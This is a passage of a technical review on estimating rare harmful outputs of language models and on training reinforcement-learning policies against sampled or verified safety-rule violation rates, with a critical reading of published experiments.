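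*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that both approaches fail on the rarest tokens. The searches often find no triggering input and return zero. QLD treats the two parts of an activation as independent when they may not be, and it tends to overestimate. In Wu and Hilton's results, the searches outperform QLD on average, but before scoring, every method's estimates were adjusted with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. Those probabilities would be unknown in practice, and the adjustment corrects the zero estimates that make the searches unreliable.

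Parulekar and Liu fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations, then applied multilevel splitting to them. Their estimates were less biased than QLD's but varied more from token to token. Which method performed better depended on the scoring rule, with QLD doing better when the rule penalized underestimates much more than overestimates. Applying splitting to activations also introduces a new way to fail, because it may find activations that no actual text produces. Some large underestimates came from a poor fit in the tails of the distribution. The tests cover only models with one to four layers, and the reference values are themselves uncertain. Even in 2³² samples (about 4.3 billion), a token with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times, which gives the reference a relative error of 48%.

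A third approach, from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), uses no samples. It approximates how a distribution of inputs changes as it passes through each layer. The method can outperform sampling on rare events, and the paper discusses using it for training when rare events dominate the loss. So far it applies to networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs, so it is of little use for estimating a trained policy's violations.

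When a model's answers to a fixed request vary randomly, a test set can be used to forecast bad outputs in a much larger deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test request was to produce a bad output, then used extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to forecast the highest probability among many more requests. They gave no uncertainty estimates for the forecasts and left testing the fit of each tail to later work. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) identify another weakness in the forecasts, which used the probability of one handwritten bad answer in place of the probability of any bad answer because sampling took a lot of computation.

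Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the full probability of a harmful answer. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Plain sampling showed the need for such estimates. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but when sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

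Their estimates generally matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and the paper reports estimating probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. The evidence is weaker for probabilities this low, because a reference of 10,000 plain samples is then expected to contain only one harmful answer, which gives it a relative error of 100%. The comparison also leaves out requests for which the reference contained no harmful answers. Rewording a request could also change the estimate, which for one request to the model Phi-4 rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the most harmful of 25 rewordings. A low estimate for one request therefore doesn't show that its rewordings are safe, just as a clean result at one point doesn't show that a safety property holds throughout its region.

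In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) sample rare answers by repeatedly modifying complete texts, but their experiments measure the readability of simple stories, not safety. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) return to splitting. Their program generates many answers at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished texts by how they seem to be developing. It copies texts in small groups and drops some from large ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups.

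On a task with a true probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, the best version gave an estimate of zero in 2.9% of runs, whereas plain sampling with the same 14,336 answers would do so in about 84%. However, the best version was only about twice as sample-efficient as plain sampling, and the standard deviation of its single-run estimates was larger than the true value. Grouping the texts by a toxicity score alone made the method less efficient than plain sampling. The paper also reports average errors of 1% to 4% for its better versions, against 10% and 35% for two importance-sampling methods, but the reference value is based on about 13 toxic stories and has a relative error of 28%, so these differences are too small to rank the methods.

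A second test gives much stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story after sampling and reused the same samples. With the widest definition, the importance-sampling methods underestimated the probability by about 60%, because they had concentrated on stories that met the original definition. The splitting estimates were off by 1% to 14%, and here the reference error was only about 6%. An engineer who expects to revise a safety rule has good reason to prefer splitting.

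Rare-event sampling can also provide violations to train on when plain sampling finds too few. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a second model to find low-reward outputs, then trains the main model to produce them less often. In a proof of concept, this gave a better balance between average performance and the probability of bad outputs than other reinforcement learning methods. A robot's trainer could similarly draw more inputs from places where the policy recently failed. Importance weights would keep the estimated violation rate correct on average, but the trainer would still need some samples from everywhere else in case violations start to occur there.

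## Training experiments that penalise a sampled violation rate

### How the penalty enters training

Marchesini and colleagues give the training program a short list of written rules. Whenever the robot's observation lies inside the region of one or more rules, the program subtracts the sampled violation rate, p̂, from that step's reward. Training therefore maximises the average of

(r₀ − p̂₀) + γ(r₁ − p̂₁) + γ²(r₂ − p̂₂) + …,

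where p̂ₜ is zero whenever no rule applies. For example, a step with a reward of 0.02 for progress towards the goal would count as −0.38 if the policy fails on 40% of the region. The robot pays this penalty even if it turns away from the obstacle on that step, because the penalty depends on what the policy would do across the whole region.

A small change in the network's weights usually changes none of the m sampled actions, so the derivative of the violation count is zero almost everywhere. This doesn't stop PPO from using it, because PPO treats the reward as a plain number and never differentiates it. In simplified form, the update follows

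Σ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, ∇ is the derivative with respect to the weights, and Aₜ is the amount by which the later rewards exceeded what was normal for that state. The penalty enters only through Aₜ.

The true violation rate also depends on the weights, so the full derivative of the objective has a second term that would push the rate down directly. This shortcut omits that term from PPO's update. The penalty for being in a given state is the same whichever action the robot takes there, so it largely cancels when PPO compares those actions. The policy can therefore learn only from how its actions affect later penalties. Turning away from the obstacle takes the robot out of the risky region and ends the penalty, while driving on may prolong it. The violation rate falls only if the network generalises from the states it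 visited to the rest of the region.

Written rules don't cover every dangerous situation, so when the robot collides, the program adds a property that forbids the action the robot has just taken within a box of fixed size around the unsafe state. In a room with fixed obstacles, fewer than one written rule applied to each unsafe state on average, so some collisions would have carried no penalty without the extra property. The extra property forbids only one action, so an engineer still has to write rules for corners where several actions are dangerous.

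Policies did better when the regions covered every possible goal position than when the regions had the same small width along every input. Policies trained with either kind of region outperformed those trained with a fixed penalty for collisions.

### Indicator costs and Lagrangian constraints

An indicator cost starts only after a collision, while the violation penalty starts as soon as the robot enters a risky region. The penalty can start earlier only because an engineer has already specified which actions are dangerous in that region, so comparing the two partly measures the value of the engineer's knowledge.

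Constrained methods set a limit l on the expected total cost J. The Lagrangian version subtracts λ(J − l) from the objective. During training, it raises the multiplier λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while the cost is below. This requires a second learned estimate, of future costs, which again depends on having enough collisions in the training data. The limit is also hard to choose, since a strict one can stop the robot from learning its task.

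The violation penalty needs neither a multiplier nor a cost estimate, but it doesn't enforce any limit, and a large enough reward for driving through obstacles can outweigh it.

### Results in simulated navigation

Marchesini and colleagues trained four versions of PPO, with ten runs each, in simulated 4-by-4-metre rooms with fixed or moving obstacles. In the main experiments, the robot could drive through the obstacles. The Lagrangian version's cost limit was the average cost reached by the version with a collision penalty.

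After training, ProVe computed the violation rates for the rules about obstacles in front, on the left and on the right. The table shows their sum, which would be 3 for a policy that always broke every rule.

| Training method | Fixed obstacles | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a penalty | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Collision penalty | 1.21 | 0.44 |
| Violation penalty | 1.11 | 0.31 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 1.21 | 0.37 |

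The published rates for Lagrangian PPO with fixed obstacles add up to 1.17, so either the total or one of the rates is wrong.

The violation penalty produced the lowest sum in both rooms, but its lead over the collision penalty is too small to be convincing. With fixed obstacles, the difference is 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.14 if the errors for the three rules are independent. With moving obstacles, the difference is 0.13, or about 1.4 standard errors. All three safety methods cut the sum by more than half with moving obstacles, so most of the improvement there came from discouraging collisions in some way rather than from using the violation rate.

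With fixed obstacles, policies trained with the violation penalty broke each rule on an average of 37% of its region, compared with 41% for policies trained without a penalty.

Lagrangian PPO was safer on some rules. With moving obstacles, it drove forward into an obstacle on 8% of the front rule's region, compared with 22% for the violation penalty. But it didn't learn to navigate effectively in that room, and a robot that seldom moves can easily have a low violation rate.

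The violation penalty also has an advantage on verified violation rates, because it trains the policy to reduce something close to them. Collisions are a harder test for it, since the collision penalty and Lagrangian PPO target them directly. Marchesini and colleagues tested the best policy from each run in a larger room that was not used in training, and counted the collisions. The last column divides the collision cost by the number of goals reached.

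| Training method | Goals reached | Collision cost | Cost per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 | 5.2 |
| Collision penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Violation penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 | 2.3 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.5 | 18.2 | 7.3 |

These results are better evidence for the method. The collision cost was 7.6 lower with the violation penalty than with the collision penalty, a difference of almost three standard errors, and the robot also reached more goals. Lagrangian PPO had about the same collision cost but reached only a third as many goals.

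Marchesini and colleagues report that the violation rate at the end of training was about 2.2% and 4.6% lower than with the collision penalty, "corresponding to 1320 and 2760 fewer unsafe policy decisions". These counts sound more dramatic than they are, because the simulated robot never made those decisions. They are 2.2% and 4.6% of 60,000, which is presumably the number of inputs the program sampled.

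The method also worked on a simulated drone without hand-written rules, using only properties that the program created after unsafe events. Over ten runs, the violation penalty gave the best trade-off between reward and cost.

### Whether the accuracy of the estimate matters

Marchesini and colleagues used sampled rates in every training run that penalised violations. They didn't train any policies with exact rates for comparison, and they didn't repeat the training with different sample sizes to see whether the final policies changed. Their comparison with ProVe shows that the estimates are accurate, but it doesn't show that this accuracy makes the trained policies safer.

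In theory, sampling error should matter little at high violation rates. A sampled estimate is right on average, and the PPO update is roughly proportional to the rewards, so sampling errors add noise without pushing the update in a particular direction. At a violation rate of 40%, an estimate from 100 inputs is typically off by about 5 percentage points, which is probably small compared with the randomness from obstacle positions and the policy's choice of actions. Even a single sampled input, which gives a penalty of 0 or 1, would be right on average. The argument is weaker for safe policies, whose penalties are mostly zero with small samples.

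Another useful test would be to apply a fixed penalty for every step the robot spends inside a risky region. If this worked as well as the violation penalty, the benefit would come from the early warning and the engineer's rules, and the program wouldn't need to estimate a rate. The main experiments don't include this comparison.

### Collecting properties during training

Writing good rules by hand is difficult, especially for robots with complicated movements. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called CROP, which builds the rules from collisions:

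1. After a collision, the program takes the observation from just before it and the action that caused it.
2. It replaces each number x in the observation with a small interval that ends at x. Together, these intervals form the region of a new property that forbids the action.
3. It compares the new property with stored ones that forbid the same action. Two properties stay separate if, for at least one input, either interval lies in a danger range (such as 0 to 0.09 for a laser reading) and the gap between the intervals is more than 0.1.
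4. Otherwise, it merges the two into the smallest box that contains both.
5. It samples 10,000 inputs from each relevant region and uses the estimated violation rate as the penalty.

The program discards all stored properties at the start of each episode, because the list would otherwise grow too long.

CROP lacks one advantage of written rules because it computes a penalty only after a collision. It therefore penalises the robot at the same moments as an indicator cost, but by a different amount. The penalty is close to 1 if the policy would choose the same action almost everywhere in the region, and close to 0 if the action was a rare mistake.

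Merging can also produce regions that lie mostly outside the original ones. As an extreme case, suppose one collision gives the interval 0 to 0.05 for all 21 laser readings and another gives 0.05 to 0.10. The merged box is twice as wide in 21 dimensions, so its volume is 2²¹, or about 2 million, times that of either original box. Only about one sample in a million would fall in either original box, so the penalty would depend almost entirely on observations unlike those that led to the collisions.

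Marzari and colleagues trained each method ten times with fixed and with moving obstacles. They used exact verification to measure violations of five handwritten rules, and tested the policies in an unseen room. The verified values are probably fractions, although they are labelled as percentages in the caption, because they are so similar to the earlier results. If so, the largest possible sum over the five rules is 5.

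| Training method | Verified sum, fixed | Verified sum, moving | Goals in unseen room | Collision cost in unseen room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty | 2.58 | 2.17 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Violation penalty, written rules | 1.89 | 1.83 | 8.2 | 84.9 |
| CROP | 1.74 | 1.66 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.22 | 2.03 | 4.0 | 2.1 |

CROP had convincingly fewer verified violations than the collision penalty. The difference is more than twice the standard error in both rooms, even under the cautious assumption that the errors for the five rules all go in the same direction. The comparison is also reasonably fair, because neither method trained on these five rules. The difference between CROP and the written rules is too small to rank them.

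The policies trained with written rules had lower verified violation rates than those trained with a collision penalty, but their collision cost in the unseen room was 35 times higher. Marchesini and colleagues found the opposite. A likely reason is that their program also created a new property after each collision, whereas the violation penalty in the CROP comparison used only the five written rules. A policy trained with that penalty receives no penalty for collisions outside the regions the rules cover. The experiments also used different sensors, with 21 laser readings instead of 11, so the cause remains uncertain.

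In the unseen room, CROP's collision cost was slightly lower than the simple collision penalty's, but by less than two standard errors. The two methods reached similar numbers of goals.

The CROP paper mentions tuning the sample size to 10,000 but gives no results for other values, so it doesn't show whether the accuracy of the estimate matters. Like the earlier paper, it converts differences in the violation rate into "fewer collisions". The largest figure, 11,740, is 5.87% of 200,000 sampled inputs, not a count of actual collisions.

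### The journal paper and its guarantee

Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined the sampled violation penalty with a probabilistic guarantee. A more detailed account under the same title appears in a 2026 doctoral thesis by Marzari, in *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*. There, the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

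m ≥ 3·ln(2/δ)/ε².

The proof uses a Chernoff bound. The expected number of violations is mp, where p is the true rate. For any η between 0 and 1, the probability that the observed number differs from mp by ηmp or more is at most 2·exp(−mpη²/3). Setting η = ε/p gives 2·exp(−mε²/(3p)). Since p is unknown but can't exceed 1, the probability is at most 2·exp(−mε²/3).

Replacing p with 1 makes the sample size much larger than necessary. For an error of at most five percentage points at 99% confidence, the formula requires about 6,360 inputs, while Hoeffding's inequality requires 1,060. The Chernoff bound also requires η to be below 1, so the proof as written doesn't cover violation rates smaller than the tolerance. Hoeffding's inequality does cover them, so the conclusion still holds.

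The guarantee applies to one estimate, for one network and one region. It doesn't cover all the estimates in a training run together, or ensure that the collected regions include every dangerous state. It also doesn't show that the policy is safe, since an estimate can be accurate when the violation rate is 80%. Marzari acknowledges that it is still unclear how to guarantee safety for this kind of reinforcement learning, and recommends checking the finished policy with a formal verifier.

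The penalty also breaks the Markov property, the assumption in reinforcement learning that the reward depends only on the current state and action. With the penalty, the reward also depends on the network's weights, so the same action in the same state can bring a different penalty later in training. One remedy is to add the policy's current action probabilities and the training step to the network's input. In the test with fixed obstacles, this slowed learning and worsened the results, so the main experiments leave the problem uncorrected.

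The thesis compares three sources of rules in the room with fixed obstacles: CROP, 15 handwritten rules, and handwritten rules plus one new property after each collision. CROP reached the most goals and had the fewest collisions. The main experiments compare CROP with the collision penalty and with Lagrangian PPO, RCPO and P3O, all three of which are based on a cost limit. Each method again has ten runs.

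By the end of training with fixed obstacles, CROP's sampled violation rate was about 4.5 percentage points lower than the collision penalty's and 1.3 points lower than Lagrangian PPO's. With moving obstacles, it was only 0.3 points lower than P3O's. CROP took at most 30% longer to train than plain PPO, and the other safety methods added a similar amount of time.

Exact verification of the best policies gave these mean violation rates over three handwritten rules:

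| Training method | Fixed obstacles | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty | 2.93% | 0.10% |
| CROP | 1.01% | 0.03% |
| RCPO | 1.14% | 0.16% |
| Lagrangian PPO | 1.08% | 0.16% |
| P3O | 1.1% | 0.08% |

These rates are much lower than in the earlier papers, partly because Marzari made the rules' regions smaller. He chose the new limits using information from the properties CROP had collected, which may favour CROP. The table doesn't show the spread between runs, so a difference as small as 1.01% versus 1.08% means little.

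With fixed obstacles, CROP's violation rate on the rule about obstacles on the right was 1.81%, while Lagrangian PPO's was 0.5%. Marzari found that the Lagrangian policy avoided violations by standing still, so safety results need to be read together with the number of goals reached.

For the unseen room, the thesis reports the same numbers and spreads as the 2023 CROP paper for CROP, the collision penalty and Lagrangian PPO, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier results. It adds results for RCPO and P3O but omits the violation penalty with written rules, which had a collision cost of 84.9.

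The experiments on three standard simulated tasks are new. One task involves a rolling ball, another a car, and the third a running robot with a speed limit. CROP gave the best balance of reward and cost over ten runs on each task, which suggests that its benefits extend beyond navigation.

### Restarting training where violations occurred

In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024) start some training episodes in places where the policy previously broke a rule, instead of adding a penalty based on the violation rate.

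As in CROP, the program draws a small box around the state that preceded a violation and merges similar boxes. It starts each episode from either the normal starting distribution or a stored box. The probability of choosing a box starts at 1 and falls steadily to a minimum. This gives the policy more practice in difficult situations, but it requires a simulator that can start from any state.

The paper proves that these restarts preserve a known guarantee for Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO. TRPO estimates a new policy's total reward from episodes run with the old one. The error in this estimate is at most

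4α²γk/(1 − γ)²,

where α measures how much the policy has changed and k is the largest advantage of any action over the policy's average. With restarts, (1 − q)k + qk′ replaces k, where k′ is the largest advantage in episodes that start from a stored box. Marzari and colleagues argue that k′ can't exceed k, so the bound is at least as tight as before. But the guarantee concerns reward, not safety, and they note that the underlying theory doesn't hold for most practical algorithms.

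Reducing q over time is supposed to return training to the normal starting distribution. But the best setting in the thesis had a minimum q of 0.5, so half of the episodes still started from a stored box at the end of training.

The experiments are much larger than those on violation penalties, with 50 runs per method and 1,600 in total. They cover a power grid, robot navigation and two simulated running robots with speed limits. The table shows the share of training steps on which the Lagrangian algorithms exceeded their cost limit.

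| Algorithm | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Power grid | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian PPO | 57% | 33% | 44% | 46% |
| Lagrangian PPO with restarts | 4% | 0% | 59% | 44% |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 51% | 17% | 58% | 64% |
| Lagrangian TRPO with restarts | 25% | 0% | 79% | 56% |

Restarts made violations much less common on the two running robots but more common on the power grid, where they put the policy into unstable conditions more often. By the end of training, all the methods met their cost limits. The ordinary Lagrangian methods earned more reward on the running robots, while restarts performed better on the power grid and in navigation. Restarts are therefore most attractive when violations during training are themselves harmful and the task is more like the running robots than the power grid.

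Exact verification of the navigation policies used three boxes from the restart method's own training runs, which favours that method. Restarts lowered the average violation rate in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the third box, the rate fell from 0.59% to 0.22% for PPO but rose from 0.8% to 1% for TRPO. The paper doesn't report the spread of these rates, many of which are tiny.

The thesis extends the method to algorithms that learn from stored experience. These algorithms may never select the few steps that follow a restart, so the program keeps those steps in a separate store and draws from both stores at every update. This improved reward and cost on the two tasks tested.

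ε-retrain doesn't use a violation rate during training, and its experiments don't compare it with a violation penalty. The two methods could work together, since one changes the reward and the other changes where episodes begin.

Recent work continues to use the location of violations. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues recommend using maps of unsafe regions to guide further training and data collection. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) adds a second training phase on states that its analysis marks as "tentatively unsafe". *VESPA* (2026) starts training episodes in unsafe regions found by a verifier.

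In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) test whether the way a program finds violations affects training. They train a safety certificate, a network that marks the states from which a given controller can stay safe indefinitely. Their program fits many decision trees to sampled states and uses them to locate boxes where the certificate is probably wrong. It then samples from those boxes, checks each state and trains only on confirmed violations. A formal verifier makes the final decision.

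The alternative was a gradient-based search, which looks only near its current point and can miss violations elsewhere. On four control benchmarks and an obstacle-avoidance task for a racing robot, the new method reached a verified certificate faster and generally certified a larger region. Clement and colleagues report the largest gains on the more complex tasks with more inputs, which suggests that a broad search for violations helps training. Their comparison doesn't show whether a penalty needs an accurate violation rate, because the program uses the samples as training examples and never subtracts a rate from a reward.

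## Training experiments with a verifier or statistical test in the loop

A violation penalty discourages unsafe behaviour, but it doesn't determine when a policy is safe enough to use. Training stops after a fixed number of steps, and a separate check then measures the result. Some systems instead run the check during training and use its result to determine what the program trains on next or whether it can stop.

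### Counterexamples from a verifier

One approach is to train a policy, run a verifier on it and continue training on the counterexamples. Raviv, Vistuch and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification*, did this for two grid games. In Frozen Lake the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, and in Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The training program treats each counterexample as a correction from an expert. This made the policies safer and reduced the number of training episodes by up to 70%. That figure excludes the verifier's running time, so the saving in total time must be smaller. The games are also easy to check without a verifier. The standard Frozen Lake map, for example, has only 16 squares, so a program could run the policy on each one.

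Trainify, which Peng Jin and colleagues published in 2022, applied the idea to continuous states. It divides the state space into boxes, then trains and verifies a neural network that chooses actions for whole boxes instead of single states. If the network breaks the safety rule, the program splits the boxes where it did so and trains a new network from scratch.

*VESPA* keeps the trained policy and fine-tunes it. Its policies are decision trees with up to seven levels, not neural networks. Each branch compares one state variable with a threshold, so the tree cuts the state space into boxes with one action each. This makes it practical to follow a whole set of states through time:

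1. The verifier starts with every permitted starting state and cuts this set along the tree's thresholds.
2. It moves each piece forward by one step, using the tree's action for that piece, and encloses the result in a box or another simple shape.
3. It repeats this for up to 200 steps, or until some piece reaches an unsafe state.
4. If one does, the program traces it back several steps, to states from which the policy might still have avoided the failure.
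5. The program fine-tunes the tree for 100,000 simulator steps, starting half of the episodes from these earlier states, and runs the verifier again.

A successful run proves that every episode is safe for 200 steps, provided the model of the environment is correct. One verification took a median of 180 seconds for CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 23 seconds for MountainCar, in which a car builds up speed to climb out of a valley. With one check at the start and one after each round, verification in the longest possible run would take about 36 minutes for CartPole and just over two minutes for MountainCar. The paper doesn't report how long the fine-tuning took, so the verifier's share of the total time is unknown.

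On MountainCar, where the requirement was to reach the goal within 200 steps, 53 of 60 runs using counterexamples ended with a proof. In a control experiment, the verifier still decided whether to accept each new tree, but all episodes began from the normal starting states, and 46 of 60 runs ended with a proof. Most of the success therefore came from further training and repeated checks, which both methods used. The runs were paired by policy and random seed. In 11 pairs only the counterexample run ended with a proof, and in four only the control run did. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time.

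The evidence that counterexamples help is stronger on CartPole. After three rounds, the verifier could prove more steps safe for the counterexample run than for the control in 26 of 48 pairs, and fewer in five. The average number of proved steps in the counterexample runs eventually rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with 85.2 for the control. However, no run was proved safe for all 200 steps, and 40 of the 48 counterexample runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory. The average reward in the counterexample runs fell from 496 to 423 out of 500, compared with 477 for the control. A likely reason is that fine-tuning episodes stopped at 200 steps, while the reward was counted over 500.

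Ordinary testing can also miss rare failures in CartPole. One tree with a nearly perfect average reward failed within 200 steps from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01% chance of catching such a failure.

### Guaranteed bounds at every training step

A guaranteed output range changes smoothly with the weights, unlike a violation count, so a program can train on it directly. Interval bound propagation computes this range with interval arithmetic at every training step and adjusts the weights to bring it within the safe limits.

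Take a single neuron with output max(0, 2a − b + 0.5), where a lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and b lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The output is largest when a is at its upper limit and b at its lower limit:

2 × 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.8.

The smallest output is 2 × 0.2 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.2. Suppose the safety property requires the output to stay below 0.5. The upper bound exceeds this limit by 0.3, and the program uses the excess as a training loss. The derivative of the bound is 0.4 with respect to the weight on a, 0.5 with respect to the weight on b, and 1 with respect to the constant. With a step size of 0.1, one update changes the weights from 2 and −1 to 1.96 and −1.05, and the constant from 0.5 to 0.4. The upper bound falls to 0.659. After two more updates it is 0.377, which proves the property for every input in the box.

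Computing both interval bounds takes about as much work as two ordinary runs of the network, so the program can do it at every update. If the final network's bounds satisfy the property over the whole region, the network provably satisfies it. If they don't, a complete verifier may still prove the property, because the interval bounds can be too wide.

These wide bounds can also reduce ordinary accuracy. Suppose two hidden units both output x, and the network subtracts one from the other and adds 0.5, so its output is always 0.5. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, so for x between 0 and 1 it gives a range of −0.5 to 1.5. If the rule requires a positive output, the training loss penalises a violation that can never happen. Training can reduce this loss by shrinking the weights, but a network with small weights is less able to distinguish inputs that need different answers.

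Sven Gowal and colleagues popularised this kind of training for image classifiers in 2018. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, networks trained to tolerate changes of 8/255 in each pixel classified only about half of the unaltered test images correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 90%. Successors such as CROWN-IBP use tighter linear bounds early in training, when interval bounds are least informative, then gradually switch to intervals.

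This kind of training would be harder for the robot's obstacle rule than for a small neighbourhood of one image, because a single interval calculation over the whole thirteen-dimensional region would give a very wide output range. The program would have to split the region into many boxes and compute bounds for each one, which would involve much of the work of exact verification.

### Searching during training and proving afterwards

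Research on neural Lyapunov control has moved the expensive proof out of the training loop. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state of a system. It is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If the controller always reduces this number by at least a fixed fraction κ, so that

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(current state),

the system must approach the goal. A proof has to cover every state in some region and every next state that the controller can produce from it. The states from which the system reaches the goal form the region of attraction.

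In 2019, Ya-Chien Chang and colleagues trained a neural Lyapunov function together with its controller, using a solver to search for states that violated the Lyapunov condition. Each such state became a training example, and training ended when the solver proved that none remained. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) write in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* that this method struggled with more than two state variables. A later method with a different kind of solver worked for a cart and pole, which has four state variables.

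Yang and colleagues used a search that takes much less computation during training. Their program samples states and moves each one along the gradient towards a larger violation. It adds the resulting states to the training set and updates the controller and Lyapunov function together. It runs the verifier α,β-CROWN only after training, several times if necessary, to find the largest region for which a proof succeeds. If the gradient search has missed a violation, the proof fails and the program tries a smaller region, so the final certificate is still correct but may cover a smaller region.

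The table gives the verification times. When the controller doesn't observe the full state, the proof also has to cover the errors in its estimate of that state, which adds variables.

| System | Variables in the proof | Hidden units in the controller | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 32 | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 32 | 39 s |
| Pendulum, only angle observed | 4 | 24 | 94 s |
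| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 16 | 1.1 hours |
| Planar quadrotor with distance sensor | 8 | 16 | 8.9 hours |

Even for these tiny networks, repeating the longest verification after each of 100 training rounds would take 37 days. The paper doesn't report training times, so the final proof's share of the total time is unknown.

Finding counterexamples with less computation was only part of the improvement. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout a fixed box, even at states outside the region they would eventually certify. Under this requirement, the gradient search kept finding violations for the quadrotor, and training never succeeded. Yang and colleagues instead counted a state as a violation only if V was below a chosen level ρ there and either V failed to fall or the next state left the box. This removed counterexamples that training did not need to fix.

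They also found an error in the code of the earlier four-variable method. For a six-variable aircraft model, the code used the smallest coordinate of a state where it should have used the largest, so it checked a much smaller region than intended. Even a sound verifier could not have guaranteed safety outside that region. After the correction, training on that model no longer succeeded.

Later work has brought guaranteed bounds back into training. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) split the region into smaller boxes during training, so that the network learns to satisfy bounds like those the final verifier will compute.

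### New samples in every round

For large systems, even one exact verification may be impractical. Han, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, studied trained networks that predict whether an electricity grid will settle after a disturbance. For microgrids, which are small local grids, a neural network assesses each connection point separately, and the program classifies the whole grid as stable only if every point passes. The largest of these networks has 300 hidden units.

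After each training round, the program draws 20,000 new combinations of grid settings that the networks classify as stable, and calculates whether each one is actually stable. It adds any mistakes to the training set, along with five similar combinations for each. Once a round produces no mistakes, the program runs a larger test with 40,000 new combinations. It also retests the networks on all the mistakes from earlier large tests, but never trains on them directly, so the networks can't pass by memorising them.

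A microgrid with 123 connection points passed after 412 rounds, and Han and colleagues call the result "almost certainly valid". With 40,000 correct verdicts, the zero-violation bound gives 99% confidence that fewer than about 0.012% of the combinations declared stable are unstable. Even if the large test had run in all 412 rounds, a union bound would raise this limit only to 0.027%. This is strong evidence that the error rate is low, but it does not prove that there are no errors.

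The networks achieved this partly by being conservative. They recognised only about 16% of the stable combinations, compared with less than 7% for an existing analytical method. The guarantee also depends on the grid's layout. When the researchers removed one connection point, the test found errors in two of 42 cases.

For larger transmission grids, the program combines exact verification with sampling. A solver verifies the smallest grids, and the final test draws 100 million samples for each grid with at least 200 connection points. The paper argues that proofs for small grids almost guarantee the result for medium-sized ones, because the same networks appear throughout every grid. This is plausible, but the proofs cover only the small grids.

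### Statistical model checking as an acceptance test

Random tests can also determine when training stops. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) combines statistical model checking with an evolution strategy, which trains a network without calculating derivatives. The program adds random noise to one copy of the weights, subtracts the same noise from another, and runs both in the simulator. After repeating this for many noise patterns, it moves the weights towards the patterns that helped. Because the method scores complete episodes, it can record exactly which starting state and disturbances caused a failure. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) reuses the approach for small controllers and adds that ordinary reinforcement learning struggles at high control frequencies, where consecutive states are nearly identical.

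Curr-ES extends the method by enlarging the region in which the policy has to be safe. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, tested it on a cart and pole and on a quadrotor. It works as follows:

1. The program calculates an ellipsoid of starting states from which a simple linear controller is provably safe, assuming a simplified model of the system.
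2. It chooses a small set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state from the ellipsoid and a sequence of disturbances.
3. It trains the policy on the scenarios with the worst results until the policy is safe in all the stored ones.
4. It tests the policy on new random scenarios. A scenario counts as a failure if the policy breaks a safety limit or earns less than a set minimum reward.
5. If any scenario fails, the program adds it to the stored set, trains further and starts a completely new test.
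6. If none fails, it stretches the ellipsoid along one axis and returns to training. If it can't find a policy that passes for the larger region, it restores the previous policy and stops stretching that axis.

The test uses ε = δ = 1%, so a pass is meant to show with 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios would fail. A run of 459 scenarios without a failure is enough, regardless of network size. Starting states are drawn uniformly from the ellipsoid, as they are for a violation rate, but each sample is a complete episode.

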